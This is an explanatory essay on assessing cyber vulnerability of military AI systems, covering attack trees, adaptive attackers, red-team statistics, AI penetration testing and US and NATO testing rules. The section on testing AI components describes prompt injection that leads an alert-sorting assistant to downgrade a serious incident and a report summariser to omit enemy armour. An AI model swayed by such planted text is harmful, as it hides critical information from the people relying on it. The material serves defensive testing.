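| Jamming | 40% | 5% |
| Disguised target | 2% | 6% |
| At least one route works | 46% | 18% |
| At least one works, if the enemy has no jammers | 9.5% | 13% |

The AI component makes the drone safer if the enemy has jammers and less safe otherwise. An assessor who drew only the AI drone's tree would see the new 6% branch but could not compare the drone's vulnerability with that of the version without AI.

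### Weaknesses of attack trees

The leaves of an attack tree are often not independent. If two steps both depend on stealing the same password, and an attacker has a 10% chance of stealing it, the chance of completing both is 10%, not the 1% that the "and" formula gives. Shared causes have the opposite effect on an "or" branch. Two routes with a 10% chance each give a total of 19% if they are independent, but only 10% if they always succeed or fail together. A tree that assumes independence can therefore underestimate the chance that a long attack succeeds and overestimate the danger of having many routes.

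The "or" formula also applies only if the attacker tries every route. In the simplified tree, an attacker with the time or money for only one attempt would have at most a 7% chance of success, and that would require choosing the best of the four routes.

Expert estimates introduce more uncertainty. Bryant recommends asking for a range that has a 90% chance of containing the true value, such as 1–15% instead of 7%. Most people give ranges that are too narrow, but he cites evidence that after training, about 85% of them give ranges that contain the true value about 90% of the time. In the simplified tree, a range of 1–15% for the ground station alone would put the total between about 2% and 16%. Spending a large sum on the ground station would still make sense near the top of that range, but perhaps not near the bottom.

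*Modeling Cyber Survivability* (Bryant, 2024) uses such ranges to estimate how an attack would affect a mission. In its example, an attacker plants malicious code in a hypothetical combat drone through a supplier (30–70% chance of success) and then triggers it by radio (65–85%). The combined chance of success is 37% on average, with a range of 22–53%. In a simulated battle without the attack, the drones hit 4.4 of five targets on average, and the force lost ten drones over 50 runs. With the attack, they hit 2.5 targets on average and the force lost 42 drones. The figures with the attack already allow for the chance that it fails. Commanders can use numbers like these more easily than a list of software flaws, but Bryant warns that the results are very sensitive to the scenario.

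All these figures assume that the enemy tries the attack. Bryant leaves the chance of an attempt to intelligence analysts, so the tree can't show whether a 7% route deserves more attention than a 2% route that the enemy is much more likely to use. Some newer models do estimate attempts. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) presents nine models that estimate how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the harm they do. These models are designed to measure how much AI helps attackers in general, so an intelligence analyst would still have to judge whether a particular state wants to attack a particular drone.

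### When attackers adapt

A more basic objection is to the risk product itself. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, criticised its use in protecting American infrastructure from terrorists. Among other faults, the formula leaves out correlations between its factors, and defenders can't use its scores to work out how best to divide a budget. Cox also argued against assigning probabilities directly to the actions of intelligent opponents, who adapt to what they learn.

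For example, suppose an attacker has a 7% chance of success through a network and a 6% chance using a disguise. The defender can spend the whole budget on the network and cut its figure to 1%, or divide the budget and cut both figures to 4%. Dividing the budget is better, because if the defender protected only the network, the attacker would switch to the disguise and still have a 6% chance. A defender who assumed that the attacker would keep using the network would choose the worse option.

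Cox recommends two-level models, in which the defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then chooses the defence against which that response does the least harm.

Attackers may also know things that the defender doesn't. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) gives the example of an attacker choosing between two ports. An attack has a 30% chance of success at port A and a 60% chance at port B. A successful attack on an undefended port would kill a million people. The defender can cut the deaths to 100,000 at one port or to 200,000 at both.

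| Defence | Lives saved if the attacker can't investigate | Lives saved if the attacker can find out whether B will work |
|---|---|---|
| Port B only | 540,000 | 540,000 |
| Both ports | 480,000 | 576,000 |

Without further information, the attacker picks B, and the defender should concentrate on B. If the attacker can investigate B first, there is a 40% chance that the attacker will learn that an attack on B would fail and switch to A. The defender then does better by protecting both, even though the published odds have not changed.

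The formula's defenders have a good reply to part of this criticism. Ezell and colleagues, whom Brown and Cox were answering, regard expected loss as a useful first indicator and point out that all probabilities depend on what the assessor currently knows. The multiplication is also correct if the assessor defines the factors correctly. Suppose a system's defences are down on half of all days and an enemy attacks on half of all days. Multiplying the two gives a 25% chance of a successful attack on any given day. An enemy who can tell when the defences are down will attack only on those days and succeed on 50% of all days. The formula also gives 50% if the assessor uses that enemy's chance of success when it attacks, which is 100%, because 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.

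The product is therefore a sound description of risk under one defence and one kind of attacker. It becomes misleading when a planner changes the defence and keeps the old probabilities. Recalculating it with the attacker's best response to the new defence largely solves that problem, but requires some knowledge of what the attacker wants and knows. When the defender lacks that knowledge, Brown and Cox recommend considering every set of attack probabilities consistent with the evidence and choosing the defence with the smallest worst-case expected loss. This cautious approach may cost more than preparing for the most likely attack.

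### What red teams add

Red teams can discover attack routes missing from the tree, and their results can be used to check its estimates. A single test usually says little about whether an estimate is right. If the tree gives an attack a 7% chance of success and the red team fails, the result is weak evidence because failure was likely anyway. Bryant therefore proposes comparing many predictions with many tests. If a tree gave ten independent attacks a 30% chance each and the red team succeeded in eight, the estimates were almost certainly too low, because the chance of eight or more successes would be about 0.2% if they were right.

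A small number of failed attacks is also weak evidence that a system is secure. If testers make 20 independent attempts and all fail, the chance of success per attempt could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

Time matters as much as the number of attempts. A team with a 5% chance of finding a way in each day has a 23% chance of doing so in a five-day test, while an equally skilled enemy with 100 days has a 99% chance. The testers in GAO's review often had only days or weeks, so a failure to break in would have shown little about whether a state with more time could.

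A red team's results also depend on its access and skill. A team that starts with a user's password tests what an insider could do, and its success doesn't show that an outsider could get that far. A team with no one who knows how to attack a classifier may test only a drone's computers and radio links, then report that the drone is secure. A useful report therefore states what the testers knew, what access they started with, how long they had and which attacks they were not allowed to try. The system's owner can then compare those conditions with the enemy's.

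### Testing an AI component

An ordinary penetration test succeeds when the testers get into a system or gain control of some part of it. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) argues that this criterion misses attacks in which nobody breaks in. Its example is an AI assistant that sorts security alerts. Without stealing a password or altering a database, an attacker uses prompt injection to make the assistant downgrade a serious incident, so no analyst sees it.

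They propose counting an attack as successful if a realistic attacker can make the AI behave in a way that defeats the system's purpose. Their six steps might look like this for a language model that summarises battlefield reports.

1. State the purpose precisely, for example that every report of enemy armour near a friendly unit must reach the duty officer.
2. Identify what the model does that affects this purpose, such as selecting and ranking reports.
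3. List the ways in which the assumed attacker could influence the model, such as social media posts or captured documents.
4. Decide before the test what counts as failure, such as a summary that omits the armour.
5. Run each attack repeatedly, since the model may respond differently each time.
6. Report the attacker's assumed access, the number of trials, the success rate and the harm.

The method distinguishes a successful attack from a model's ordinary mistakes. If planted text changes a summary but the armour still appears in it, the testers have found what Allahbakhsh and colleagues call a behavioural susceptibility, but the attack hasn't yet defeated the summary's purpose. If the model omits the armour without any attack, it has a quality problem. If every attack fails, the result applies only to the attacks and conditions tested.

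Telling these results apart can take many trials. Suppose a model omits an important report in 5% of normal runs and in 9% of runs with planted text. A difference of that size could easily be chance with 100 runs of each kind, but almost certainly isn't with 1,000 of each. The testers would have to repeat the trials for each new version of the model.

The proposal is a sensible extension of existing practice. The paper acknowledges that good penetration tests already consider the effect on an organisation's work, and it illustrates the method with an example rather than measured results. The method suits a classifier with one job better than a general-purpose model, because someone has to define failure for each use.

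Testers can take ideas for attacks from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of methods for attacking AI. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, modelled it on ATT&CK, its catalogue of methods that hackers use against ordinary computers. ATLAS also covers how attackers prepare, such as by reading the target's published research to learn what kind of model it uses.

Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025) report in *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* that the ATLAS catalogue lacked some threats to AI, including ways to copy commercial language models by querying them. They compiled 93 threats, 26 from incidents in ATLAS, 12 from a separate database of AI incidents and 55 from research papers. They used a language model to extract information from the papers, so some entries may be wrong, and ATLAS may have added threats since. Even a complete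 catalogue wouldn't show which methods a particular enemy could use against a particular system.

The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, recommended in *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) that the Air Force add attacks on the AI component to traditional cyber testing. These attacks should try to make the component unavailable, corrupt its output and extract private information from it. The report also calls strong cyber defence the first line of protection against many, and probably most, attacks on AI. An Air Force tester with a limited budget therefore shouldn't drop the test of the network that carries the model's data to fund attacks on the model.

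### American rules and the power to waive them

Congress sets some American testing requirements and the Pentagon sets others. According to Bryant's 2024 briefing, section 223 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2022 requires integrated survivability testing across all types of threat. Testers must therefore consider cyberattacks together with missiles and jamming, which should help them detect attacks that work only in combination.

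The act for fiscal year 2026 added duties specific to AI. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026) lists binding requirements for AI cybersecurity frameworks, teams from several parts of the department to assess AI, and "sandboxes", separate environments for trying out AI systems. These requirements create the means to test AI components, but how well the tests represent a real enemy will depend on how the Pentagon carries them out.

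The Pentagon can relax its own rules much more easily. On 9 January the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department, issued an AI strategy to its senior leaders. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the strategy lists testing, certification and permission to operate on military networks among possible "blockers". A Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive requirements that don't come from statute. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* reports that this power covers any such requirement that slows the delivery of AI.

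The board can't cancel a test that Congress requires. But if only a Pentagon rule, not the statute, sets the test's length and the testers' access, the board could waive that rule. The programme might then comply with the law by running a two-day test from outside the network, which would show little about how vulnerable the system is to an insider or a patient state. These accounts show that the board has this power, but none reports a case in which it waived a security test.

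Defense Secretary Hegseth argues that delay is dangerous too. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes him as saying that barriers in areas such as testing are now "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". His argument holds when slow approval keeps an older, more vulnerable system in use, or when a model is obsolete before its test ends. Zhang and colleagues similarly conclude from electronic warfare in the Second World War that the side that reacts faster when a system is defeated gains an advantage. But a side must notice the defeat before it can react, and an owner who skips the test may take longer to notice an attack because they may not know how the model normally behaves.

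Faster testing would be better than less testing. The Army is trying to speed up security approval for vendors' software with Project Gatekeeper, which went live in October. It will soon use the most advanced AI models in the security tests, according to *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models* (Mitchell, 2026). These models could probably find ordinary software flaws much faster than people can. It is less clear that they could tell whether a painted vehicle will fool a drone's camera, which someone has to test outdoors.

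Outsiders will find it harder to judge the results of weapons tests. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reported in August that the Pentagon was ending its public reports on these tests. The Pentagon says cuts to the independent test office will save money, while critics warn of costly mistakes. Secrecy denies enemies some information about weaknesses, but the public reports already left most cyber findings to classified versions. Without the reports, the public also loses access to basic facts such as how many systems the office assessed.

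### NATO's approach

NATO's members agreed in their 2021 AI strategy that military AI should have explicit, well-defined uses and be tested for those uses throughout its life. The Pentagon had adopted nearly the same principle in 2020. Congress can require the Pentagon by law to run a particular test, but NATO can't compel its members to run one and relies largely on their own certification procedures. Two allies could therefore follow the same principle and test the same drone very differently.

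An enemy may also attack more than the AI component. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, expects enemies to use hackers, jammers, special forces and conventional strikes to degrade NATO's AI. It also says that cheap systems will be difficult to shield because protection adds cost and weight and reduces endurance. An alliance-wide test of a drone would therefore have to include flights with the protective equipment on board, because a drone that resists jamming may no longer be able to reach its target.
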